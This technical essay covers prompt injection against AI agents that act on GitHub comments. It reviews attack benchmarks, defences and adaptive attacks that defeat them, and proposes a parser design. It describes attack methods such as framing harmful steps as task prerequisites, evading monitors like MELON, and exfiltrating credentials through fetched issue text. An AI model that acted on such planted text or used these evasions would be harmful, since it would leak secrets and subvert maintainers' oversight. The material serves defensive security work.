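Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation they are breaking into. They had also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. But the concealment requirement lowers the rates, because an attack counted only if the model's reply hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Concealment hardly matters for a bot that runs unattended, since an attacker already has the stolen key before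 anyone reads the bot's reply.

Models have improved since then. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the resulting benchmark: the chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance within 15 attempts was 20.0%. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

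### How all of these figures can be true

Attempts are rare and current models resist most of the attacks already in circulation, but many workflows are open to attack. Wang and colleagues confirmed 496, and *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack in a collection of 112,568.

This is partly because the studies count different things. The census divides attacks by all public items, including items in projects with no agent to attack. Nobody knows the number of attacks per exposed agent, which is the rate a maintainer would want. An exploitable workflow can also go unharmed for years because nobody has tried to attack it.

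The other part is the difference between an attack written for one target and a sample of existing attacks. The competition's organisers took successful attacks from each model and ran them against the others. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Judged by that sample, Opus 4.5 would have looked immune. But participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly found 44 distinct attacks that the organisers kept for their collection, and those succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model.

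The offline test of the 43 GitHub attacks resembles the Qwen sample. Strangers wrote those texts for other agents, in some cases many months earlier, and the researchers tried each one once on newer models. The four zeros are good evidence that those models can withstand what is now posted on GitHub, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who targets one particular project.

Anyone can read a public project's workflow file, which often gives the agent's instructions, its tools and the model it uses. An attacker can copy the repository and practise in private, as Khan did when he tested the flaw at Cline. In the competition, about 199 of every 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 failed, and the organisers recorded every one. An attacker practising on a copy would keep such failures private and post only the version that worked. One attack in a census may therefore follow hundreds of attempts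 that nobody else saw. However, an attack that has worked once on a model does not always work again.

On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that trying again helps less in those.

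Vendors' own tests differ in the same way. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on attacks it already knew, in one kind of tool, and reported a robustness score of 0.963 out of 1. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 against an attacker that adapted to the model's behavior. That attacker succeeded against the browser agent about 31% of the time without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The tests are too different to show which model is more robust.

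No attack succeeded against Opus 5 when it was later run on the same browser test of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks adapted to their target can still reliably mislead models that do well on public benchmarks.

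## Can escaping, marking or training make the text safe for a model to read?

Marking untrusted text, or training a model to distrust it, makes prompt injection less likely to succeed, but neither makes the text safe for a model to read the way escaping makes it safe to put in a database query. Researchers have broken most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. The best models of 2026 resist injection much better than those of 2024, but whether that is enough depends on what the agent could do when an attack succeeds.

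### Why escaping works for SQL but not for English

Escaping a value means rewriting any characters that a parser would treat as structure. In standard SQL, two consecutive apostrophes inside a quoted string stand for an ordinary apostrophe. If the bot doubles every apostrophe in a comment, "don't" becomes "don''t", and the database engine reads the whole comment as one string. The programmer can be sure of this whatever the comment contains, because SQL's grammar fixes which characters can end a string.

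English has no such grammar. No character marks the point where a quoted passage stops influencing its reader, and a request can take the form of an order, a question, a statement of policy or a remark about what normally happens next. A filter can't delete all the orders either, because bug reports are full of them, such as "open the settings page", "click Save" and "restart the app". The model has to understand these as steps that somebody took. Only meaning and context distinguish them from instructions to the bot, and no rule about characters can capture those.

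The tags that label each section of a model's input have a formal grammar. They are reserved tokens, so software can strip them from a comment before the model receives it. The comment's author then can't close the section for untrusted text and open a fake one for the operator's instructions. This is worth doing, but it guarantees only that the tags are genuine, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

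### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest defence is to put a marker line before and after the comment and warn the model that everything between them is data. A variant called prompt sandwiching repeats the maintainer's instruction after the comment, so the model reads it last. If the example bot summarised comments, its prompt would ask for a one-line summary, give the comment between two markers, and ask for the summary again. Using a new random marker for each run stops the contributor from guessing it, but the hidden passage still reaches the model word for word.

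Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed changing the text itself so that its origin stays obvious to the model throughout. Spotlighting has three versions. Delimiting is the marker-line method. Marking spreads a signal through the whole text, for instance by replacing every space with a caret, so that "tests fail on Windows" becomes "tests^fail^on^Windows". Encoding rewrites the text in a reversible code, such as one that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "retest" into "ergrfg". The model has to decode the comment before using it, so encoding suits only models that decode reliably. The researchers reported significantly fewer successful attacks across several tasks and models.

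Google DeepMind later tried marking on emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes inserting a control token after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body, and adding a warning to the system instructions. The researchers found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of familiar attack phrases, which made the model less likely to act on them, though it could still summarise the email fairly well. This is less encouraging than the original explanation, because if the model is failing to recognise certain phrases rather than keeping track of who wrote what, an attacker can look for phrases that survive the marking. The researchers also expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

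### Training on separate channels

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) aimed for something closer to a parameterised query. A program in front of the model takes the maintainer's instruction and the comment as separate inputs, strips any reserved tokens from the comment, and joins the two with reserved delimiters. They trained models on input in this format, including examples where the data contains an instruction that the correct answer ignores. For example, the model might be told to summarise a comment that also requests a poem, and the correct answer would be a summary without a poem.

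*SecAlign* (2024), from some of the same researchers, keeps the delimiters and the filter but trains the model on pairs of answers, one following the trusted instruction and the other following the planted one. Training the model to prefer the first answer shows it what to avoid as well as what to do. In both methods the two inputs still end up in one sequence of tokens, so keeping them separate depends on training, whereas a database engine has the separation built in.

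StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to almost zero. GCG, a technique that uses a model's weights to tune a string of characters until the attack works, was a harder test. It had succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models. SecAlign brought the rate to less than a quarter of StruQ's, which its developers took as a hint that secure models might be possible. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested GCG on more varied tasks, where it scored over 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) broke defences of this type with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

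### Training a model to rank its instructions

Large laboratories also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a web page, file or tool result. If the operator allows only the 12 labels, a model that follows the hierarchy would refuse a maintainer's request for a thirteenth. It would also treat the hidden passage in the contributor's comment as information about the comment, not as an instruction to follow.

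Such training helps only as far as the model generalises from the attacks it was trained on. Google DeepMind generated attacks, trained Gemini 2.5 on them, then tested the model with an automated method that generates many candidate attacks, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the time that "no model is completely immune" and described its goal as making attacks harder and more expensive.

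### Screening the input

A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that reads the comment first and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. If the example comment scores above a threshold, the bot skips it. This is easy to add because the maintainer doesn't have to change the main model. Google lists classifiers as one of five layers of defense around Gemini, along with measures such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm actions. But a threshold strict enough to catch attacks that read like ordinary project business also blocks honest bug reports that quote an attack.

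Some screens use the main model's behaviour. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent calls the same tool in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has evidently changed its behaviour.

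Other filters are meant to remove only the suspicious part of a document. A recent one, *MINE* (2026), scores each span for relevance to the task. Its developers tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings and planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the document. On a question-answering test, the attack succeeded 4.76% of the time and the model answered 85.45% of questions correctly. On a harder version, those figures were 23.20% and 65.13%. This was the best accuracy of any defence in the comparison, but the developers designed the attack, and others may find stronger ones.

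### The attacker moves second

Until late 2025, researchers mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests reveal little, because a real attacker can study a defence before choosing what to write. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences. Ten concern prompt injection and two concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

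The researchers used four kinds of attack. The gradient method calculates how changes in the text would alter the model's output, so it needs access to the weights. The reinforcement learning method trains a language model to write attacks, based on how well they work. The search method uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks. The fourth method was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked whichever method seemed most likely to work.

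| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Close to 0% | Every case tried |
| Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Close to 0% | Every case tried |

The classifiers did little better. The search method got past three of them (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON let through 76% of attacks when the search used no information about how it worked. That rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could plant text telling the model to behave well whenever someone asked it for a summary.

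Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Prompt sandwiching doesn't help against this, because reminding the model of its task makes it more likely to carry out the supposed prerequisite. Classifiers also have trouble detecting these attacks, because the text looks like a routine administrative rule.

The test conditions favored the attackers, who had no fixed limit on computing power. The search method could also see each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. But the human participants had less feedback and still produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the search method succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting they tested as delimiters,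 so their result may not apply to encoding. They still think classifiers are worth having because classifiers stop careless attackers.

### Newer tests

Adapted attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adapted attacks on each of several defences around a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adapted ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. The paper attributes this to defences that judge each piece of text by itself, without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task, and to training sets that cover too few kinds of attack.

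*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes that a classifier scoring 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade.

Developers of new training methods have become more careful about their claims. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a fresh attacker against each defended model. *RAISED* (2026) tried a published attacker of this kind on its own defence, but against most models the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves this test out of its results, explaining that an attacker that fails to learn is no evidence of a strong defence, and calls robustness to adapted attacks an open question.

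In the most demanding recent test of instruction ranking, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which planted text tries to cause a harmless but irrelevant action. For example, an agent might be booking a tutoring session when the tool's reply tells it to record somebody's blood pressure. Using harmless actions avoids overrating a model that ranks instructions poorly but refuses a planted instruction because it is harmful. Harmless actions also matter in their own right, because an attacker can combine steps that each look innocent into a harmful result.

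Sixteen AI agents, in eight teams of two, wrote the attacks. Each could try 20 times on a scenario, for a total of 320, and they shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts. The strongest attacker used Gemini 4 Argon. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed:

| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
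| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Google had switched off its usual protections around Gemini, so the table measures the models alone. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than the other models. When the attacker was a weaker model that could not see Argon's reasoning, Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios. That fell to 87% when the attacker was as capable as Argon, which suggests that progress in models helps attackers as well as defenders. The stronger attacker was also better at making the unwanted action look like a step the task required, much as the successful attacks of 2025 did.

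Attackers did better when they could see the target's reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 100% to 92%. A project that prints its agent's reasoning in a public log may give attackers the same advantage.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary code that inspected each answer before delivering it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Because it checks only answers, it would not stop an agent from sending a secret out through a tool.

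### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed over many. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance passes 50% at 139 attempts and reaches 95% at 598.

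Real attempts are rarely independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can err in either direction. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, as the Opus 4.5 results suggested, so successes cluster. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 (a safety report published with a new model) reports a test in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts against Claude Mythos 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 24 scenarios, but it did so in only eight. In the other 32, another hundred attempts of the same kind might all have failed.

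An attacker that learns from failure can counteract the effect of clustering. In the Google DeepMind test, the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a steady rate, it would have succeeded in about 26% by the end, and clustering should have lowered that figure. It actually succeeded in 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could partly be chance, but it is what one would expect if the attacker was improving as it went.

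Copies of the same bot break independence in a third way. If 200 projects run the same template on the same model, an attack that works on one will probably work on most of the others. The attacker can test the attack in private before posting anything.

### The same model against a better attacker

How much the attacker matters is plainest in Anthropic's system card of September 2026, which used the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. Gray Swan had by then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic also tested its probes, which inspect the results of tools for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The figures are for models with extended reasoning switched on:

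| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 was the same in the first two columns, but a maintainer who had read only the first would have thought it quite safe. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast, because it had practised on the test scenarios, while real attackers usually know their target less well and risk detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for a private company's email assistant but less reassuring for a public repository, because anyone can copy its workflow file and practise on it.

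Results on fixed collections also become outdated. Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks to its benchmark by September, when the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July.

### Will better models make the ban unnecessary?

There is a good case that escaping, marking or training will make untrusted text safe for a model to read. On the updated Gray Swan benchmark, 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, which had no protection designed for prompt injection. In Anthropic's browser test, with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against it in 110 scenarios. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, all the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were actually on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate classifier diverts requests that resemble hacking to that model.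 No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Attacks on GitHub are rare too. Nakibly and Babo tested five models on the attacks they found, and four of the models followed none of them. Meanwhile, a strict ban does harm every day, because a bot that may not read bug reports can't summarise them, sort them or notice that two describe the same fault. People who read untrusted text also get deceived sometimes, and no project forbids its staff to open email. On this view, a maintainer should use the best model available, add a classifier and accept a small remaining risk, as with most software.

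This argument is right for many jobs. Suppose a model can only choose one of 12 permitted labels for each issue it reads. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting the wrong label applied, the expected damage is a few seconds of a maintainer's time, since one click corrects the label. Forbidding the model to read the issue would do far more harm than it prevented, even if attacks succeeded much more often.

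That argument is weak for an agent that holds a credential. One successful attack is enough, and cancelling the key afterwards doesn't undo what the attacker has already done with it. A single stolen token was enough to publish Cline's altered package, which stayed up for eight hours. The attacker also chooses when to try and which text to post, so an average success rate over many attempts is a poor measure of the risk. Hardly anyone would treat a 1% chance of a stranger's code in a public release the same way as a 1% chance of a wrong label.

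A maintainer also can't count on each new model being safer than the last. In the June tests, Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, which had withstood every coding attempt. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The model that answers may also not be the one the maintainer chose. With the older coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid answer. The 2,826 clean results are limited too, because they come only from requests that the hacking classifier let through, which may have been the milder ones.

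Kurakin and colleagues, who work for a company that sells these models, conclude that effective defences should probably not rely on hardening the model alone. When an agent has to read untrusted text, its designer can also limit what a deceived model can do. The example bot can recognise its three commands without a model, so using one isn't worth even a very small chance of losing the staging key.

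## How can an agent carry out a comment whose text the model never sees?

A short program can read the comment in the model's place and pass on only a typed command. A typed command is one of a fixed set, with arguments that ordinary code has checked. The program only compares strings, so it can't follow an instruction. If the job needs a model, the model receives a prompt that the maintainer wrote in advance.

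### From the delivery to the prompt

If the bot runs on the project's own server, the design fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
handle(delivery):
    if the signature is wrong: stop
    event = decode(delivery)
    if event is not a new comment on our repository: stop

    author  = event.comment.author
    issue   = event.issue.number
    command = parse(event.comment.body)
    discard delivery and event

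    if command is NONE: stop
    if not may_give(author, command, issue): stop
    run_agent(build_prompt(command, issue))

parse(body):
    line = first line of body, minus trailing spaces
    if line == "/retest":         return RETEST
    if line == "/deploy staging": return DEPLOY
    for label in OUR_12_LABELS:
        if line == "/label " + label: return LABEL(label)
    return NONE
```

A workflow can skip the signature check because GitHub starts the job itself. Accepting only new comments keeps edits from triggering the bot again, but a second delivery of the same comment would still get through and needs a separate fix. The permission check comes after parsing here because each command has its own rule. A project with one rule for all commands can check the author first and parse only comments from people who have permission.

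When `parse` recognises a label, it returns the copy from the project's own list, so no character the contributor typed could get through even if the comparison were too loose. `build_prompt` then picks one of three templates and fills in the label and the issue number. It never receives the body, so a programmer who later edits a template can't insert the body by accident.

These three commands don't need a model, because ordinary code can restart the tests, apply the label and run the deployment script. The design is more useful when a command starts a job that needs some judgement, such as watching the staging server after a deployment and deciding whether to restore the previous version.

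### Bots that worked this way before language models

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, tests its code with a command bot called Prow. Prow's documentation describes how the system handles a comment that says "/test all". GitHub sends the comment as a webhook delivery, and a component called hook turns it into an event object and passes it to a set of plugins. One plugin checks whether it may test this pull request, works out which jobs the comment asks for, and writes a record for each job. Another component starts the job from that record, and a third reports the result on the pull request. The documentation's sample record, from May 2017, contains the job's name, the repository, the versions of the code to test, and the pull request's number and author, but none of the comment's text.

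Jenkins X's *ChatOps* page lists much the same commands for another system, with a note on who may give some of them. This is good evidence that developers will accept having to type fixed commands. These bots can't summarise a bug report or answer a question, and developers don't expect them to.

### Two comments, one prompt

The design has a property that a programmer can state exactly. Let *a* and *b* be any two comment bodies, and let *m* be the details that GitHub supplies, such as the issue number. Then:

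*If parse(a) = parse(b), then prompt(a, m) = prompt(b, m), byte for byte.*

The contributor's comment and a bare "/retest" on the same issue both parse to RETEST, so the model receives the same bytes either way. This holds for any model, however long an attacker practises on a private copy. Spotlighting, classifiers and training only lower an attack's success rate, which the next attacker may raise again.

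The property also limits how much a commenter can tell the model. One retest command, 12 labels, one deployment and "no command" make 15 outcomes. Choosing among them conveys log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, which is less than one letter conveys (4.7 bits). The maintainer can read every prompt the bot will send before switching it on.

The commenter also chooses which issue to comment on, which adds about 10 bits to the count in a project with 1,000 open issues, though the model sees the issue only as a number. Someone who posts many comments can pass 3.9 bits with each, but these add up only if the agent keeps information from earlier runs.

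Small changes to the grammar alter the figure enormously:

| What the parser accepts | Possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One command from the list, or none | 15 | 3.9 |
| Up to three commands in a row | 2,955 | 11.5 |
| One command with a 40-digit commit identifier | About 10^48 | 160 |
| One command with a 200-character reason | More than 10^395 | 1,314 |

The last row is the dangerous one. Suppose a maintainer lets people add a reason after "/retest" so that the agent can mention it in its report. The model is then reading untrusted text again, even though the bot still has a list of commands and a parser. With 95 printable characters available, each character carries about 6.6 bits, and 200 characters are easily enough for a planted instruction.

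A commit identifier, the string that names one exact version of the code, is much less dangerous than you might expect from its 160 bits. It contains only digits and the letters a to f, so it can't spell out a sentence, and the program can compare it with the pull request's real commits. Alauda's *Trigger PAC Pipelines* documents a command that takes one, "/ok-to-test" followed by the commit identifier, which the software validates if the project's configuration requires it. If the program accepts only the latest commit, the argument gives the commenter no choice. A good rule for new arguments is to accept only values that the program can find in a list it already has.

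The bit count measures influence over the model and has little to do with how much damage a command can do. "/deploy staging" is only one of 15 possible outcomes, but a stranger who is allowed to use it can deploy to staging without prompt injection.

The property must also hold for everything the model reads during the run. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a workflow that Anthropic used to sort issues in its claude-code repository. The opening prompt identified the issue by number and told Claude to fetch the details with a tool, so the prompt would have been the same whatever the issue's text was. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed that instructions in the fetched text could still lead Claude to copy the workflow's credentials into the issue, where anyone could read them.

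An agent that follows the strict design therefore has no tool that can fetch comments, issues or pull requests. It can't read test output either, because the contributor's code can print anything. An agent that reruns the tests and explains from their output why they failed no longer follows the strict design, even if nobody put the comment in its prompt.

### Commands that nobody meant to give

A parser can keep untrusted text away from the model and still find a command the commenter didn't intend. The most common cause is probably a pattern that matches anywhere in the text. Prow's guide to configuring jobs includes an example trigger that matches "qux test this", optionally followed by "please", and any match starts the job. A comment asking people not to "qux test this" yet would also start it. The same mistake would be more serious with "/deploy staging".

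Prow's own approval command, `/lgtm` ("looks good to me"), is stricter. *lgtm* (2024), its published code, uses the pattern `^/lgtm(?: no-issue)?\s*$`, which must match a whole line. The pattern allows one fixed option and trailing whitespace, but no free text.

A pattern that matches only whole lines can still match text that nobody meant as a command. A maintainer who explains the bot to a newcomer may put "/deploy staging" on its own line in a code block. A line inside a hidden HTML comment would match too, and a maintainer who pasted the text might not know it was there. GitHub marks each line of a quoted reply with ">", which prevents a match, but people can also reply by email, and some mail programs copy the earlier message without marking it.

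The example parser avoids all of these by reading only the first line. Anything that could quote or hide the command would have to come before it, and then the first line would no longer equal "/retest". But if somebody writes "Thanks!" above the command, the command won't run. The bot can reply with a fixed message about the format, as long as it doesn't repeat the comment. A project that wants to allow commands anywhere in a comment would need a full Markdown parser that identifies quoted text, hidden text and code the same way GitHub's does.

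Look-alike characters are mostly harmless if the comparison is exact. A "/retest" spelled with the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e" isn't a command. But in some programming languages, matching that ignores capitals also treats the Kelvin sign as a "k" and an old form of the letter s as an "s". If the program then passes on the characters it matched, later code may receive a label that looks right but isn't on the list. Returning the project's own copy of the label prevents this.

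Prow accepts one or more commands in a comment. This is convenient for people, but it multiplies the possible outcomes, as the table shows, so one command per comment is easier to reason about. If the parser accepts any number of commands, only the comment's length limits how many there can be. The parser also needs rules for commands that contradict each other and for comments whose author is allowed to give only some of the commands.

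Discarding the body also helps little if another field carries the same text. Prow gives each test job on a pull request variables that include the pull request's title and branch name, and the job's full specification repeats both. That is reasonable for a test job, but a programmer who pastes the specification into a prompt, perhaps because it looks like structured data, gives the model two fields that a stranger wrote. Wang and colleagues treat the whole event record as untrusted for the same reason, since an expression that inserts the record inserts every field in it.

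File names are untrusted too, because whoever opens a pull request can give a file in it a name that reads like a sentence. GitHub account names allow only letters, digits and hyphens, but those are enough to write a short phrase. The prompt can instead identify the issue, the comment and the account by the numbers GitHub assigns to them.

### Who may give a command

GitHub supplies the author field, so the program can rely on it to identify the account. To find out what that account may do, the program should get its current access to the repository from GitHub. Each comment also comes with an "author association", such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor. Using it would save a request, but it describes a relationship to the project, not a permission. A contributor has an earlier commit in the project but may have no right to change anything now. A member belongs to the organisation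 that owns the repository but may not have write access to it. The association can also understate access. Nakibly and Babo point out that GitHub reports members who keep their membership private as contributors.

Different commands need different rules. According to Prow's *Plugins* page, any collaborator may give "/lgtm" on a pull request other than their own. For "/approve", Prow checks allowlists called OWNERS files, which name the people responsible for each directory. If anyone else types it, nothing happens. The developers say they keep these lists in the repository because GitHub has no audit log for changes to its teams, while anyone can inspect a file's history. In the example, a list of three or four names would be enough for "/deploy staging".

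"/retest" runs the contributor's code on the project's machines, so it is riskier than it looks. Kubernetes trusts a pull request if its author is a member of the organisation or if a member has commented "/ok-to-test". The bot originally had to search every comment for that approval. Kubernetes' *New label for trusted PR identification* proposed recording it as a label instead, partly to simplify the code. A label is also harder to forge than a line of text, because GitHub lets only people with suitable access set one. The example's maintainer would have to keep any such label out of the bot's 12 labels, or a "/label" comment could grant permission.

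The program must also check that the person who wrote the command has permission to give it. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case where the permission check and the cut-off for later comments depended on different events, so each looked correct by itself.

### Bots that passed the check automatically

Programmers often exempt bots from access checks, and several documented attacks have exploited such an exemption. RyotaK read the code of claude-code-action, the component that Cline used, and found that its write-access check approved any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without looking up its permissions. The programmers presumably assumed that a repository's administrators install the bots that act on it. But anyone can create a GitHub App, the kind of account that gets such a name, and install it on a repository of their own. The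 app can then open issues on any public repository, as any person can.

The component has two modes. The one that responds to mentions of Claude also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the one that runs a prompt from the workflow file did not, so an outsider could start it by writing an issue. The component's own repository ran a workflow of this kind, so a successful attacker might have changed the code that other projects download. Wang and colleagues found the component in 5,212 of the workflows they collected.

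RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026 and dates the fix to 16 January. Anthropic's developers added the human check to the second mode, so it rejects bots unless the project allows them. In the pull request, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (2026), they described the change as a remedy for rapid repeated runs that had got some users banned. A maintainer reading that description would have had no reason to treat the update as urgent.

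Another version of the mistake involves Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's dependencies. Some projects merge its pull requests automatically after checking that the "actor" is Dependabot. Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* explains that the actor is whoever last acted on the pull request, who may not be the person who opened it. In Lupin & Holmes' *First Week, First Hack* (2026), about a package with 40 million weekly downloads, a researcher opened a pull request from a branch that Dependabot made in his copy of the repository. The check failed because he was the actor. He then asked Dependabot to redo its work on the branch, which made Dependabot the latest actor. BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* reports that attackers used this kind of flaw against the Kong Ingress Controller project in December 2024. None of this requires a language model. For a comment bot,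 the safe field to check is the comment's author, which doesn't change when someone else acts.

Both mistakes come from treating a name as proof of authority. An allowlist of exact accounts works better, and Prow has a setting that lists permitted apps by name. Anthropic's current *Security* page also recommends explicit lists, and warns that the component doesn't check whether an allowed bot has access to the repository. If the project sets the list to the wildcard "*", which matches everything, any app that anyone creates may be able to start the agent with its own prompt. OpenAI's *Security* page for its Codex component rules out the wildcard for custom bots, so a maintainer has to name each one.

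OpenAI does accept a wildcard for people, which lets anyone start the workflow. Wang and colleagues found one in the company's own codex repository, in a workflow that put each new issue's title and body into the prompt. Anthropic published an example workflow with the equivalent setting, and RyotaK says many projects inherited it. The setting is tempting because a bot that sorts strangers' issues is useless if strangers can't start it. RyotaK advises against it even for jobs with few permissions, and says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

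Counts from Wang and colleagues suggest that a built-in check on who started the job makes vulnerabilities much less common. Anthropic's full component, which has this check, accounted for 13 confirmed vulnerabilities in 5,212 workflows, or 0.25%. Its lower-level component, which doesn't, accounted for 20 in 227, or about 9%. People who choose the lower-level component may well differ in other ways, but it is hard to explain a 35-fold gap without the check.

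A wildcard is less risky with typed commands, at least for "/label", because a stranger could only apply one of the 12 labels.

### Notes from the project's own agents

The hidden notes that some projects' agents leave for each other are commands too, so a program that reads them needs to parse each note with a fixed grammar and check who posted it, as the example bot does. Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting notes only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

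This would cause most projects little trouble, because project insiders wrote 94% of the notes in the census and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. But the author association would be a bad way to recognise insiders. For 299 notes, about a fifth of the total, GitHub listed the author only as a contributor, and the researchers had to check the commit history to confirm that the author led the project. A check that accepted only owners, members and collaborators would have rejected all of those notes.

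An agent that has read untrusted text can defeat the author check by repeating what it read. Suppose the project runs a summarising bot under a trusted account, and a stranger gets it to begin a summary with "/deploy staging". The command then comes from an account on the list. Prow's test plugin prevents this by ignoring comments from bots. If agents need to give each other commands, the account that posts them should never post text that a model wrote after reading untrusted text.

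### A test for identical prompts

The identical-prompt property is easy to test, because it requires no judgement about whether a text is an attack. The test gives the bot several bodies that contain the same command and compares what the model would receive:

```
expected = all_text_sent_to_model("/retest")

for extra in [hidden_passage, terminal_output, random_text()]:
    body = "/retest\n" + extra
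    assert all_text_sent_to_model(body) == expected
```

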